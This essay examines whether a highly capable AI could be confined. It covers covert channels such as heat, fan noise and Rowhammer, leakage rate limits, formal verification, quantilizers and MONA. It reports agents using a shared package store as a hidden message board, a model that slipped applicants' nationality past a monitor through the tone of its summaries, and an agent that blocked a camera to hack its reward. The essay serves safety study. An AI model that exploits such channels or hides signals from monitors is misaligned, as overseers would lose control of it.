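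*AGI Ruin* points out that AlphaZero surpassed all accumulated human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. It also cites a theoretical limit on learning from evidence, which is that one bit of information can rule out at most half of the probability spread over the remaining hypotheses. Singling out one of a million equally likely hypotheses therefore takes at least 20 bits. A single webcam picture can contain millions of bits, so this limit allows far faster learning than people manage.

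But the evidence also has to bear on the question. In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. A reader of the newsletter Understanding AI quoted this in a comment as an example of overstating what intelligence alone can do. Yudkowsky did say that the theory might not be the leading hypothesis, and three frames could hardly favour it over Newton's. At 30 frames a second, the apple falls about 2 centimetres in that time. The two theories' predictions differ by at most about a billionth of that distance, less than the width of an atom. A better reasoner could think of the right theory sooner, but it would still need a more precise instrument than a webcam to confirm it.

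Go is an unusually favourable case because a program that has the rules can generate as many games as it likes without interacting with the outside world. An agent that wants to know how air moves in a particular flat has to take measurements there. An AI system may, however, be able to experiment constantly on one physical object, the computer it runs on. If it can run programs and time them, it could learn a lot about that machine that nobody has bothered to find out. A confined agent is therefore more likely to discover a quirk of its own hardware than a general law.

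AI systems will almost certainly discover some facts unknown to humans in this way, since much simpler systems already have. Neural networks learned to tell men's retinas from women's using only labelled photographs. But they learned nothing they could act on, and the argument depends on knowledge that an agent can use.

### Does knowledge bring power?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that we should worry about power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, rather than intelligence. Modern people have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but can alter the planet's climate because of better tools and more accumulated knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely, but they think people can still stop capable systems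 from gaining dangerous amounts of power. Theorists of superintelligence are pessimistic about this and concentrate on giving systems the right goals.

They also think that games such as chess give a misleading impression of how far AI can outperform people. Fast calculation matters a great deal in chess, but they expect it to matter as much in relatively few real tasks. In many others, part of the outcome is unpredictable for anyone, and people already perform close to the limit.

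A forecasting example shows what such a limit would look like. Suppose that, on all the available information, a candidate has a 70% chance of winning an election. One common score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 or 0 and a lower score is better. A forecaster who says *q* can expect a score of

0.7 × 0.3 + (*q* − 0.7)²

which is 0.21 for a perfect forecaster who says 70% and 0.22 for a human who says 60%. The first term stays the same however clever the forecaster is, so even perfect judgement would gain very little.

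The weakness of this reasoning is that the limit depends on the available information. A coin toss is a fifty-fifty guess for a spectator, but much less uncertain for someone with a high-speed camera and a computer. If an agent has information that people lack, the human limit doesn't apply to it, and whether agents will have such information is the point in dispute. An agent also doesn't have to predict everything to choose a plan. It can pass over the thousands of plans with uncertain results and look for one whose results it can predict well.

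Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Both predictions could be used to test their view. They discuss persuasion tests in which people who were persuaded gave up nothing, or at most a £20 bonus that went to charity, and they don't think such tests show much about dangerous requests. AI success at changing opinions or raising donations would therefore not settle whether the second prediction is right, though it would make their confidence harder to justify.

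Persuasion matters so much because the argument for unforeseeable options is hardest to answer when it concerns human minds. Carroll's limits on unknown particles don't rule out discoveries about psychology. *AGI Ruin* lists optical illusions, hypnosis, psychosis and the afterimages left by bright lights as signs that brains respond to some inputs in ways people understand poorly. It concludes that a superintelligence could probably defeat people by means they would not understand even if they saw the strategy. The examples show that the brain has odd responses, but none of them gives an outsider reliable control over what a person does. They aren't evidence that a few sentences could make anyone do anything, but they are a reason to be careful about letting a very capable system talk to its guards.

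### Limits without a complete list

Some limits hold even when we can't list every option, so the last step in the argument, from an incomplete list of options to the absence of any safe limit, does not follow. The rule that keeps a chess bishop on squares of one colour applies to every move, including moves in games that nobody has imagined. Conservation of energy similarly applies to any machine, even one that hasn't been invented yet.

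A limit of this kind is only as reliable as the rule it follows from. Memory protection was also meant to cover strategies no one had thought of, but Rowhammer violated the assumption it depended on. A limit that follows from well-tested physics deserves more trust than one that follows from a chip's specification. The limits engineers most want, such as "no information leaves this machine", usually depend on both.

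*AGI Ruin* claims that if people can understand all the effects of an AI's plan before it acts, the AI must be much weaker than they are in that domain. This doesn't follow in mathematics, because checking can be far easier than finding. People and proof-checking software confirmed the Kakeya results that came from AlphaEvolve's constructions, which people had not found themselves. The claim is more plausible for plans in the physical world, where a reviewer might confirm that a plan achieves its goal but has no procedure for checking every side effect.

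### Surprise, danger and escape

Writers often predict that capable agents will surprise people, assume that those surprises will be dangerous, and conclude that nothing can confine the agents. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

Surprises will almost certainly occur. Even simple searches with no understanding of physics have repeatedly produced them, and there is no obvious reason why agents that also reason and experiment would produce fewer.

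A surprise is dangerous only if it gives the agent a large effect on something people care about and the agent has some reason to use it. Most unforeseen options, such as a quirk that makes a circuit slightly faster, don't meet both conditions. But the incidents of 2026 show that agents with network access sometimes take routes their operators didn't expect, and that this can harm outsiders. These incidents are good evidence that some surprises will be dangerous, although they involved ordinary computer security, not facts beyond human understanding.

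The five premises don't establish the much stronger claim that no confinement can work. That claim also requires that every practical arrangement leaves some channel open, that the channel is strong enough to be useful, and that the agent can discover it from inside before anyone notices. Arbital leaves open whether the highest reasonable probability of having really contained an AI, under the best conditions and with no rich output channel, is more like 20% or 80%. The more pressing objection to its imaginary proof machine is that the machine would be nearly useless.

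*AGI Ruin* is firmer, arguing that confinement can work only on relatively weak systems because the human operators are not secure. It also says that none of the difficulties it lists is impossible to overcome in principle, and that people could overcome them with a century and unlimited retries. Its pessimistic conclusion therefore depends heavily on the expectation that people will have little time and the assumption that the first serious failure will be fatal.

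Yudkowsky's 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a chapter called "We'd Lose". According to the book's online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 6*, the chapter addresses the objection that even a superintelligence can't break the laws of physics. A Lawfare reviewer considers the book's central thesis unproven, partly because Yudkowsky and Soares don't conclusively settle whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. That judgement seems right for the general argument. Getting from "it will know things we don't" to "we would lose" requires knowing how strong the particular options are, and abstract reasoning about knowledge can't show that.

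### Would ordinary flaws be enough?

Even people who expect catastrophe may not need unknown facts in their scenarios. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* gives the example of an AI with internet access that emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order, then gets an unsuspecting person to mix the results, which assemble into microscopic machines. Yudkowsky presents these machines as something that known physics allows, though it is far from established that anyone could build them this way. He describes the scenario as a lower limit on what a superintelligence could do. The scenario also relies on a familiar human weakness, since people have always been open to bribes and lies.

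One could conclude that facts unknown to humans add hardly anything to the danger. A simple calculation shows when this is true. Let *q* be the chance that an agent looking for a way out finds a workable route through ordinary flaws, and let *u* be the chance that it finds one through human-unknown facts if the ordinary routes fail. Its total chance of getting out is

*q* + (1 − *q*) × *u*

If *q* is 90% and *u* is 10%, the total is 91%, and unknown facts contribute just one percentage point. Work on passwords, patches and permissions would then reduce the risk most. But if that work brings *q* down to 1%, the total falls to about 11%, and unknown facts account for roughly nine tenths of it. These numbers are only illustrative, but unknown facts can go from a negligible part of the risk to most of it once the known weaknesses are thoroughly fixed.

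The value of *u* also depends on the kind of unknown fact. For new laws of physics, Carroll's evidence suggests a value very close to zero. For undiscovered quirks of particular chips, cables and power supplies, it should be much higher, because people keep finding such quirks in equipment they thought they understood. An agent would have to rely on either kind only if defenders had already closed the easier routes, including those that go through the people who run the system. Maintainers can patch a flaw in a package store in a few weeks, but they have no comparable fix for an operator who can be tricked or bribed.

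## Can designers limit a channel they do not know about?

Designers can sometimes make a flaw useless without knowing about it. For example, removing a computer's network card also removes any undiscovered faults in the card. Designers can also limit how fast information gets out, prove that a system obeys a rule, or test it under many different conditions. None of these measures requires a complete list of channels, but each depends on the designers' other assumptions being correct.

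### Isolation and the confinement problem

Lampson's 1973 note on the confinement problem described leaks through bills, file locks and machine load. It also considered a drastic remedy, which he called total isolation, under which a confined program may not call any other program. Lampson thought this impractical because most useful programs need services from others. He therefore allowed calls to programs that the customer trusts, and required any untrusted program that a confined program calls to be confined as well. Everybody has to trust the operating system, since every program uses it, but his subtlest leaks ran through two parts of it, the file locks and the sharing of processor time.

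File locks show why listing channels is hard. Programmers added them to stop two programs from changing a file at the same time, and nobody thought of them as a way to communicate. But one program can send a message by locking and unlocking a file if another program can detect the lock. In 1983 Richard Kemmerer described a procedure for finding such channels, the shared resource matrix. An analyst lists every attribute of every shared resource, such as whether a file is locked, and marks which operations can read it and which can change it. An attribute that one program can change and another can read is a possible channel.

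This is much better than asking which parts of a system are for communication. It would have flagged the package store that OpenAI's agents used as a message board in 2026, because every sandbox could write to it and read from it. However, the attributes in the matrix come from somebody's description of the system, so an attribute such as the temperature of the case will be missing unless the analyst thinks of it.

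Removing a shared component works better than analysing it, because removal also eliminates channels nobody knows about. Anyone who kept secrets and untrusted programs on separate, unconnected computers in 2010 was safe from Spectre years before researchers described it.

But unconnected computers in the same room can still pass data through heat or sound. In *BitWhisper* (2015), Mordechai Guri and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University sent between one and eight bits an hour between two unconnected PCs up to 40 centimetres apart. One PC worked hard to heat itself up, and the other detected the warmth with its built-in temperature sensors. *Fansmitter* (2016), by Guri's group, showed that a computer can send data by sound even with its loudspeakers removed. The group varied the speed of the computer's cooling fans so that a phone up to eight metres away could pick up data from the noise, at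 up to 900 bits an hour.

The researchers had put cooperating software at both ends, which a confined agent could not count on. Still, these experiments suggest precautions beyond removing cables. Distance weakens heat and sound, and a computer with no temperature sensor can't receive BitWhisper's signal, although it also can't protect itself from overheating. Some sharing will always remain, because a useful computer has to release heat and give somebody an answer.

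### Limits on the rate of leakage

Lampson suggested limiting how much information covert channels can carry, as a less demanding alternative for customers who can tolerate some leakage. The US Department of Defense adopted this approach in its 1985 criteria for trusted computer systems. Under those criteria, channels slower than one bit a second were acceptable in most settings, and channels faster than 100 bits a second were a serious concern.

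A much stricter limit would be 0.01 bits a second. Over 30 days, that allows

0.01 × 30 × 24 × 60 × 60 = 25,920 bits

or about 3.2 kilobytes. This is enough for roughly 540 words of plain text, and more if the sender compresses it. How much protection that gives depends on what the designers are trying to keep in:

| What leaves | Size | Time at 0.01 bits a second |
|---|---|---|
| A yes-or-no signal | 1 bit | 100 seconds |
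| A random ten-character password | 66 bits | Under 2 hours |
| A strong encryption key | 256 bits | About 7 hours |
| A large AI model with a trillion parameters of 8 bits each | 8 trillion bits | About 25 million years |

The limit would stop a large model from copying itself out but would hardly delay the leak of a password. It also applies only to outgoing information, so an agent that receives information freely could still learn a great deal about the outside world.

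A rate limit can cover methods of encoding that nobody has imagined. Suppose an agent may send only one yes-or-no answer every 100 seconds. However it chooses its answers, they can't carry more than 0.01 bits a second, because each has only two possible values. But if the agent also controls when each answer appears, and an observer can time it to a tenth of a second, there are 1,000 possible moments for each answer and 2,000 combinations of answer and moment. Each answer can then carry log₂(2,000), or about 11 bits, so the real limit is about eleven times what the designers thought. They can fix this by holding each answer until a scheduled time, but only if they have noticed that timing can carry information.

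Limiting the intended output does nothing about heat, sound or radio waves. For those, the designers need a physical bound. Claude Shannon's theory of communication gives one for a signal received against ordinary thermal noise. Whatever the sender's method, the rate can't exceed

*S* / (*kT* ln 2)

where *S* is the signal power that reaches the receiver, *T* is the temperature that sets the noise, and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature to energy. At room temperature, each bit needs at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

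That is a tiny amount, so the bound is very loose. Suppose a program can control one microwatt of a computer's radio emissions, and the computer is in a very good shielded room that weakens radio waves ten billion times. An ideal receiver that caught everything leaking through the walls could, in theory, collect about 35,000 bits a second. To reduce that to 0.01 bits a second without better shielding, the designers would have to add random noise about 3.5 million times stronger than the natural noise, at every frequency the program could use.

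No real receiver would come close to 35,000 bits a second. It would catch only a small part of the signal and would have other noise to contend with. But designers who rely on that are making assumptions about the receiver as well as the computer. A trustworthy bound requires them to know, for each physical medium:

- the most power that software can control, including through components such as fans and power regulators;
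- how much of that power gets past the barrier in the worst case, including through door seals and power cables;
- how close and how sensitive the best available receiver could be, and the least noise it would face.

Designers also have to add up the leakage through every medium, because even a perfect bound on radio leakage does not limit leakage through sound. Carroll's evidence against undiscovered forces means that the list of media is probably complete. The difficult part is measuring how a particular machine leaks into each one.

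### What a proof guarantees

Tests cover only the cases that somebody runs. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, and no computer will ever try them all. A formal proof can cover every one, because it reasons about a mathematical model of the program and a computer checks each step. What it establishes has this form:

if the machine behaves like the model, and the stated conditions hold, then the program always obeys the rule.

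The best-known example in operating systems is seL4, a kernel, which is the core part that controls what other programs can access. In *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009), Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C code meet its specification. Later work extended the proof to the compiled program on some processors and added a proof of confidentiality, which concerns whether one program can learn another's secrets.

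The seL4 project publishes the assumptions behind its proofs. The hardware must work as specified, be free from tampering, and stay within its normal operating conditions. Some low-level code, such as the code that starts the machine, must be correct. Devices other than the processor must not write to memory in ways the model leaves out.

The confidentiality proof also assumes that the hardware model includes every relevant information channel. The project acknowledges that this is false. The proof covers channels through data that the kernel stores but not timing channels. The proof is still valid, but its conclusion applies only to the channels in the model.

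So the proof can't exclude a channel that is missing from the model. Rowhammer also violates the assumption that the hardware works as specified. In *Phoenix* (2025), researchers at ETH Zurich and Google used it to flip bits in all 15 of the modern memory modules they tested, all from one large manufacturer. If a flipped bit falls in the kernel's own data, the proof no longer describes what the machine will do.

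Designers can sometimes add a known channel to the model. In *No Security Without Time Protection* (2018), Gernot Heiser, who helped to create seL4, and his co-authors Qian Ge and Yuval Yarom called for a new contract between hardware and software. Processor makers would have to let the operating system separate or reset any hardware state that affects timing. A proof could then assume that the contract holds, but somebody would still have to check that the chip meets it.

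### Can proofs contain a system smarter than its designers?

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed a far more ambitious use of proofs in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). They want powerful AI to run only on hardware that will not run software without a proof that the software meets human requirements. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so a small, simple program could confirm a proof that was written by an untrusted AI and that no human could follow. They argue that the guarantee would not weaken as the AI got smarter, because no amount of intelligence lets a system do what is mathematically impossible.

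*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, sets out a more general framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a certificate that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The certificate may bound the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out. Because the world model is the designers' own, the framework makes the dependence on their model explicit.

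Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs give certainty about symbols, not about the physical world. He adds that the threats people worry about most involve biology and society, which nobody can model in enough detail, and that even a good model would need measurements of the starting conditions that nobody can take.

Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, gives a basic reply to critics in *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025): the framework offers guarantees relative to a model, not certainty about the world. That is a fair reading of the 2024 paper, but she thereby concedes much of Dickson's point, because the value of the guarantees then depends on how good the model is.

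But a model can be useful without being accurate in every detail. If a robot arm's rigid links add up to two metres, and the arm is bolted down, it can't touch anything three metres from its base. Designers can show this without knowing about friction, the arm's software or the software's objective. Models that overestimate what a system can do are often much easier to build than models that predict what it will do, and Dickson's objection has less force against them.

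This works for the arm because its links may stretch by a millimetre, but there is a metre to spare. Confidentiality normally has no such margin, because even a tiny effect can carry a message if someone can detect it. A proof that *nothing* leaks therefore needs a nearly perfect model, whereas a proof that less than some amount leaks can tolerate a few errors. For unmodelled channels, physical limits and rate limits with generous margins seem more promising to prove.

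AI has meanwhile made proofs easier to write. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025), Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues asked language models to write programs and prove that the programs met a formal specification. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for such proofs, but only 44% in Verus, which works with the Rust language, and 27% in Lean, a general proof system. On a related test in Dafny, the best success rate rose from 68% to 96% in about a year. This progress reduces the labour that has made verified software so expensive, but it doesn't make hardware models more accurate, because the tasks take the specification as given.

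Even a perfectly verified operating system would have let OpenAI's agents leave messages for each other in the package store, because the agents had permission to write to it. Verification could have prevented this only if someone had written a rule that the sandboxes must not influence each other and applied it to the store.

### Testing under varied conditions

Thompson planned to test each circuit on about ten chips, at different temperatures and supply voltages, to stop circuits from relying on one patch of one chip, as his tone discriminator did. He wanted the chips to come from separate batches so that they would differ as much as possible. The chips could run in parallel, so the extra tests would not slow the search. He admitted that success was uncertain, because no set of chips could cover every combination of conditions.

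Whitley and colleagues report that he built such an apparatus and named it the Evolvatron. Gordon and Bentley, in *On Evolvable Hardware*, describe a follow-up in which he took the final population from the original experiment and continued evolving it on five chips. He kept the chips at the limits of the conditions he wanted the circuit to tolerate, which included differences in temperature, voltage, packaging, nearby electronics and output load. Some robustness evolved in four of the five cases.

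A later attempt went further. Thompson and Layzell (2000), in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design*, evolved a new circuit for the same two tones. Silva and Floriano (2009), in *Aplicação de algoritmos evolutivos em circuitos eletrônicos*, a Portuguese summary of that work, explain that each candidate ran on four chips that differed in manufacture, temperature and power supply, among other things. Its score was its worst result on any of them:

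*score* = min(*E*₁, *E*₂, *E*₃, *E*₄)

where each *E* is the result on one chip. Taking the minimum is much stricter than taking the average. A circuit that earned 2 points on three chips and nothing on the fourth would average 1.5 and beat a circuit that earned 1.4 on all four. With the minimum, the first circuit gets nothing and the second gets 1.4.

The finished circuit worked in all the conditions and even at −50 °C. Its output made no unwanted changes during a 24-hour test. Its one weakness was that it took a few input cycles to respond when the tone changed. It also worked in a digital simulation without any fine adjustment, although the simulation ran more than 60,000 times slower than the chip. The new circuit was sturdier than Thompson's original, which had never worked in simulation, and closer to the designers' model of the chip.

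Varied conditions probably explain much of this, but Thompson and Layzell also supplied a 6 MHz clock in the new experiment, which the original circuit lacked. Evolved circuits did not have to use the clock, but a circuit with a steady clock has less need for odd physical effects to measure time.

This method can't reveal a circuit's dependence on something all the chips share. According to Silva and Floriano, all four chips took their clock signal from a single crystal. A circuit that depended on that crystal's exact frequency would have worked equally well on every chip.

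### Random variation in simulators

Randomized simulators for robots rest on the same idea. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*, observes that a simulator has to be accurate only about the things a robot's controller relies on. He therefore divides a simulator into two parts. The "base set" consists of a few interactions between the robot and its surroundings that the designers model with some care, such as how the wheels respond to the motors. The "implementation aspects" are everything else, included only because a simulation can't have gaps.

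Suppose the designers know only that a sensor pointed in a certain direction gives a reading between 0 and 13, but the program has to produce a specific number. If it always produces 7, a controller may evolve that works only when the reading is 7, and it will probably fail on a real robot. Jakobi therefore randomly varies how the program picks the number from one trial to the next. A controller can then score well consistently only by relying on the reading being between 0 and 13, which is true of the real sensor. He also varies the base set a little, so that the controllers learn to tolerate its errors.

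Jakobi tested this with two very crude simulators built from tables of values. One produced controllers for a small wheeled robot performing a simple memory task. The other produced controllers that used a camera to steer a robot towards a triangle and not a square. In both cases, controllers that scored reliably well in simulation also worked robustly on the real robots, even with very noisy images. A crude simulator can therefore be safer than a detailed one if its designers randomize the parts they made up. Jakobi says the hardest step is identifying those parts, because they are often subtle by-products of how somebody wrote the program. Designers won't think to vary a value if they don't notice that it is arbitrary.

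### Why shared regularities survive

Suppose a candidate's score on one chip is

*S* = *M* + *Q* + *R*

where *M* is the part the designers modelled, *Q* comes from quirks of that chip, and *R* comes from an unmodelled effect that is the same on every chip. If the three parts are independent and follow bell curves with variances of 9, 1 and 1, then *Q* and *R* each supply about 9% of a high score on average. Now suppose the designers average the score over ten chips with unrelated quirks. The variance of the quirk part falls to 0.1, so its share drops to about 1%. The share of *R* rises slightly, to about 10%. Adding more chips would shrink the quirks further but leave *R* alone.

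Layzell's radios show how a circuit that exploits an unknown channel could survive testing under varied conditions. Testing them on ten boards in ten laboratories would have eliminated any circuit that depended on one odd transistor. But if every laboratory had PCs in it, an amplifier that picked up their signals could have done well in all ten. Box surfing survived the randomized versions of hide-and-seek in the same way.

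A circuit can pass the tests even if it relies on a feature that some chips lack. If 99% of chips have the feature, there is a 90% chance that all ten test chips will have it. The search can then produce a circuit that fails on one chip in a hundred.

Varied conditions remove the fragile exploits and keep the ones that work everywhere. This is a drawback for safety, because any exploit that remains is more likely to work outside the laboratory too. One example is a fault that every copy of an operating system shares.

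The method is also weaker against an agent that can investigate its surroundings. One of Thompson's circuits had to use the same wiring on every chip, so a quirk that helped on one could hurt on another. An agent that can run tests first could identify its chip and use that chip's quirks. Its habit of looking for quirks would then earn a reward in every condition.

Designers can remove a shared regularity from the tests only by adding a condition where it is absent, such as a shielded room without PCs, and they normally have to suspect the effect first. One way to search for unsuspected effects is to compare simulation with real hardware. Gordon and Bentley describe work by Adrian Stoica and colleagues, who tested some circuits in each generation in simulation and others on real hardware, to favour designs that work in both. Stoica's group suggested that the same set-up could instead reward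 circuits that behave differently in the two. The search could then find physical effects that the simulator leaves out, which designers could examine before letting a more capable agent use the same hardware.

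## Can training avoid selecting strategies that no one understands?

Even under varied conditions, an optimizer keeps whatever scores highest. Designers can also reduce the pressure to find or use an unknown channel without closing it. One way is to choose at random among good options instead of taking the best. Another is to train an agent only on the immediate reward for each step and a person's judgement of where that step will lead.

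### Choosing at random among good options

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI safety, proposed a kind of agent called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the problem quantilizers are meant to address with the example of an AI whose goal is to make money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash. If the AI searches for the best possible plan, it may choose one its operators would never have considered.

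A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, which gives the probability that someone trustworthy would choose each action. For the cleaning robot, this could be how often human cleaners would follow each routine. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected score, keeps the top fraction *q* of the distribution, and picks from that fraction at random. With *q* = 1, it imitates the cleaners. As *q* approaches zero, it gets closer to always picking the highest-scoring routine that any cleaner would follow.

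Let *D*(*a*) be the probability of action *a* under the base distribution and *Q*(*a*) its probability under the quantilizer. The actions that the quantilizer keeps had a total probability of *q*, so it has to multiply their probabilities by 1/*q* to make them add up to 1. It discards the others. For every action, therefore,

*Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*) / *q*

Now let *c*(*a*) be any cost that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by *c*(*a*) and adding up over all actions gives

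expected cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/*q*) × expected cost under the base distribution

Suppose an action drawn from the base distribution has a one in a million chance of causing a catastrophe. With *q* = 0.01, the quantilizer's chance is at most 100 times as high, or one in 10,000. The risk reaches that limit if every catastrophic action scores in the top 1%, which is plausible if the catastrophe comes from a channel that raises the score.

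The proof does not depend on what the harm is or how it arises, so the bound applies equally to a channel the designers overlooked and to one that no human knows about. The designers need to know only that the base distribution rarely causes harm, and they can learn this from experience without knowing what causes the harm. A million trials without harm would make them 95% confident that the base rate is below about three in a million. But they have to notice the harm when it happens, which is difficult if it is a slow leak of information.

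### How hard can a quantilizer push?

In the earlier example of a rare channel, which gave one candidate in 10,000 a bonus of 20 points, the best of 100,000 candidates had a modelled part of only 4.5. Quantilizers choosing from the same population would do as follows:

| *q* | Chance of picking a channel user | Average modelled part of the score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 5.3 |
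| 0.01 | 1% | 7.9 |
| 0.001 | 10% | 9.2 |
| 0.0001 | 98% | 0.4 |

Lowering *q* helps the designers until *q* approaches the frequency of the channel, at which point almost all of the benefit disappears. They don't know that frequency, so they should choose *q* well above the rate of any harm they could have missed.

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes a simple approximation that draws several outputs from a generative model and returns the one that scores best. It can only return an output that the model drew, so with 100 draws, any given output is at most 100 times as likely to be returned as it would be with a single draw.

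Taylor also proved that quantilizers get the highest expected score of any strategy that raises no action's probability by more than a factor of 1/*q*. According to a comment on *Explained simply quantilizers*, this result is more important than the general idea of staying close to safe behaviour. Developers already penalize chatbots during training for drifting from the original model, but that penalty grows only with the logarithm of the increase in an action's probability. A high enough score can therefore still make a very rare action nearly certain, whereas a quantilizer's limit stays the same however high the score is.

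### Where the quantilizer's guarantee weakens

A quantilizer's guarantee covers one decision. If a quantilizer makes 10,000 independent decisions, each with a one in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 63%. Sampling all 10,000 decisions from the base distribution would give a 1% chance.

A channel that takes several steps to use is a worse problem. If a person would take each of three required steps with a probability of 1 in 100, the whole sequence has a base probability of one in a million. An agent that quantilizes each step separately with *q* = 0.01 may take all three with certainty. Quantilizing whole plans limits the probability of the sequence to one in 10,000, but the designers then need a trustworthy distribution over whole plans, which is much harder to get. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

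The base distribution can also be bad itself. If one cleaner in 20 happens to finish beside the radiator, and those routines get the lowest dust readings, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.05 will finish there every time. A language model that imitates people may also make rare mistakes that no person would, and the quantilizer will favour any that score well.

Finally, the cost must never be negative, which rules out hidden benefits that offset hidden harms. Suppose half of the base actions do unnoticed good and the other half do equal harm, so the average effect is zero. If the harmful half scores higher, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.5 will choose only harmful actions. *When to use quantilization* concludes that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, pure imitation is the only strategy with any guarantee. The paper argues that this assumption suits fully general, autonomous tasks, because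 their consequences can spread widely.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested the method on three simulated tasks with deliberately misspecified scores. In one, a jumping robot was supposed to move forward but earned its score by leaning forward. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent learned to lean until it fell over. In all three tasks, quantilizers trained on human demonstrations did better at the real task than agents that maximized the score. However, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 was clearly better than plain imitation only for the jumping robot, and quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks. One of those two, a pinball game, was the only task that met the conditions for the guarantee. The experiments therefore support avoiding full maximization more than quantilizing in particular.

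### Rewarding only what an overseer can foresee

Quantilizers limit how strongly an agent favours high scores. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind instead limit how far ahead training optimizes, with a method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA).

Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each action to increase the total of all the rewards that follow:

*r*₁ + *r*₂ + *r*₃ + …

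If an odd first step leads to a large reward at step 50, training will strengthen the first step even if nobody knows why it worked. MONA adjusts each action to increase only

immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer can be a person or another model, but has to make the estimate without seeing what the action led to. The agent can still learn long plans, but only those whose steps look sensible to the overseer.

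MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which the agent needs at least two steps to get the undesired reward. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no training incentive to influence later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to influence the approval it gets for the current step, for example by making a bad action look good.

### Three experiments with MONA

In the first experiment, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for tests that were correct, whether or not they were thorough, and then for code that passed. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, which made the second step easy. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on thorough tests that the researchers had withheld. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote better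 code. Both methods used the same rewards, and both models tried writing trivial tests during training, but only ordinary reinforcement learning strengthened that strategy.

The second experiment produced a covert channel. A model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected the loan using only the rewritten version. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers designed the synthetic data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored higher than should have been possible without knowing the nationality, yet almost never triggered the monitor.

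The model trained without MONA had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. One application came from a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The model's summary described her debt-to-income ratio as very low. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", the new summary warned that she had very little disposable income. Either summary would look reasonable to someone who read only that one. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its results.

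The third experiment used a small grid in which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. The game ends when a camera detects a box going in, so an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the rates in the data that the original team released. A neural network trained in the ordinary way blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of games and did what the designers intended in 7.7%. With MONA, the figures were 0.0% and 99.9%.

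The contrast is very large, but the overseer in the grid experiment was close to ideal, because its approval was calculated from an agent that already behaved properly. When Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the approval, the agent had to look further ahead to do the task well, which made it more likely to block the camera. They still found a setting that worked without any hacking, even with large errors. The two language-model experiments used less perfect approval, but each had only two steps.

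### Where the approval comes from

An obvious way to improve an overseer's judgement is to show the overseer the outcomes. In the loan experiment, the researchers tried this by giving each rewritten application to a fixed copy of the model and using the quality of the copy's decision as the approval. The agent soon learned to put nationality into the tone again. Nobody had approved of the tone itself, but the copy responded to it and made better decisions, which increased the approval.

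Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of ways for overseers to judge an agent's steps. The safest is to ask whether a step would help the overseers finish the task themselves, but this restricts the agent to plans they could carry out. They can allow more plans by asking whether the step would help a capable agent. They could also consult a prediction market, but traders might notice the hidden signal, correctly predict a high reward, and drive up the approval without telling anyone why. At the other extreme, the overseers run the whole plan and pass back the final reward, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

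Running the plan in a simulator is one step safer than that, because training then can't reward the use of any real channel that the simulator leaves out. It can still reward exploiting faults in the simulator, as it did with box surfing.

Heath replaced the ideal overseer in the grid with trained models. With the best version, the agent did not hack, but it did the intended task in only 11.9% of games. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so it had hardly learned to do anything, including hack. The result is weak evidence about whether an imperfect overseer is safe. Heath's overseer also included a model trained to predict hacking, which designers could not build for a channel they didn't know about.

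### Would approval stop a step that relies on an unknown fact?

Suppose the robot's overseer has never heard that water droplets affect dust sensors. The robot's score depends on the sensor's reading at the end of the routine, and halfway through, it sets off for the radiator. Ordinary reinforcement learning would eventually strengthen this move because a low reading follows. The overseer sees the robot leave a dusty floor for no apparent reason and doesn't approve, so MONA does not strengthen the move. The overseer's ignorance helps here because MONA does not reward a strategy for its results when people would not recognise it as workable.

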